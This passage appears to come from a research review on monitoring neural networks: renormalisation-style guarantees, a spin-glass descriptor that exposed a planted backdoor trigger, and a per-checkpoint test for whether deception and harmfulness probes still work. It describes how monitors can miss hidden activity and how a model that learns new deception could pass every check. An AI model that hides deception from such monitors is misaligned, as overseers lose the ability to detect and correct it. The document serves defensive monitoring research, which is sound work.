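Some physicists hope to go beyond testing and derive guarantees. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting renormalisation, which replaces a detailed description of a system with a coarser one that still predicts chosen large-scale quantities. For a neural network, the quantity could be performance on a task or a measure of dangerous behaviour. Researchers would separate a small set of relevant features from the remaining detail, then prove that changing only that detail cannot alter the chosen quantity by more than a stated amount.

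For a deception monitor, such a bound would limit how much could hide in the parts of the activations the monitor ignores. Greenspan and colleagues also hope to detect the points where different features become relevant. They expect some of these changes to be sharp and to mark conditions where behaviour is fragile, but note that smooth changes may matter just as much.

So far these are aims. Greenspan and colleagues expect rigorous results first in toy models, and they consider only a probabilistic guarantee realistic, despite the "worst-case" in their title. They don't assume that networks share the universal behaviour that makes renormalisation powerful in physics. It is also hard in practice to decide what counts as irrelevant. They mention low-variance directions as one candidate, but the experiment by Gurnee and colleagues showed that a component with little variance can have a large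 effect on the output.

*A Spin Glass Characterization of Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) reports results only for small networks. Li turns a trained network into a Hopfield network by making its connections symmetric, then lets 1,000 copies evolve at various temperatures. The average size of the overlap between copies, used as an order parameter, is much higher at low temperatures for trained networks than for random ones.

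In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, this overlap began to rise only after loss and accuracy had levelled off. Test accuracy was above 99.9% before and after a large change in the overlap. Li also planted a hidden trigger in a network's initial weights and then rescaled them to look like ordinary random weights, but the overlap still revealed the difference. After light fine-tuning, this network was as accurate as a normally trained one but easier to attack with the trigger.

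The descriptor can therefore detect changes that do not show up in accuracy, but Li did not test whether a probe would fail when the descriptor changes. It also does not detect every case, because planting a trigger in the input images had no comparable effect. Simulating a Hopfield network the size of a large language model would take too much computation to be practical.

### A test at every checkpoint

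A developer can test the effects of a sudden change without knowing whether it is a true phase transition. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows part of how to do this. It fitted a new harmfulness probe at every layer and every step of fine-tuning. Harmfulness stayed readable almost everywhere, although it became harder to read in some later layers in one of the three training setups. New probes show whether a concept is still readable, but a developer also has to test the old probe to know whether the existing monitor still works.

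A fuller test would repeat four measurements at each checkpoint, always on the same texts:

1. **Old probe:** its AUROC, and its catch rate and false-alarm rate at the cut-off in use.
2. **New probe:** the same figures for a probe fitted to the new activations and tested on held-out examples.
3. **Direction drift:** the cosine between the concept's direction now and in the original model. The difference between the average activations of the two classes is a more stable measure of direction than the probe's weights.
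4. **Overlap:** the cosine between the probe and the directions of concepts that it might confuse with deception, such as fiction or obedience.

The combination of changes suggests what to do:

| Change | Likely cause | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the false-alarm rate moves | scores have shifted | reset the cut-off on harmless text |
| Old probe gets worse, new one does not | the direction has moved | refit the probe |
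| Both get worse | the concept is harder to read linearly in this layer | try other layers and non-linear probes |
| Overlap with another concept rises | the probe may respond to both | add examples that separate them, then refit |

The set of harmless texts has to be large. With 5,000 texts, a 1% false-alarm rate gives about 50 alarms, with a standard deviation of 7, so a doubling to 100 would be unmistakable. With 500 texts, the same doubling would be from about 5 alarms to 10, which could easily be chance. Measuring the catch rate requires many deceptive examples for the same reason. The outliers in Pythia are also a reason to test the neighbouring checkpoints before acting on a single bad result.

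Frequent tests are necessary because a first-order transition can happen without warning. If a measurement jumps between two checkpoints, the developer can repeat the training and save more checkpoints in that interval. This would show whether the change took ten steps or ten thousand, and whether the probe failed when the model's behaviour changed.

The old probe is worth keeping after a refit, because in Jayabahu's game an older probe still worked where a newly fitted one failed. If the two probes start to give different results on some texts, those are the ones to examine by hand. But the test covers only the kinds of deception in its examples, so a model that learned a new kind during training could pass every check.
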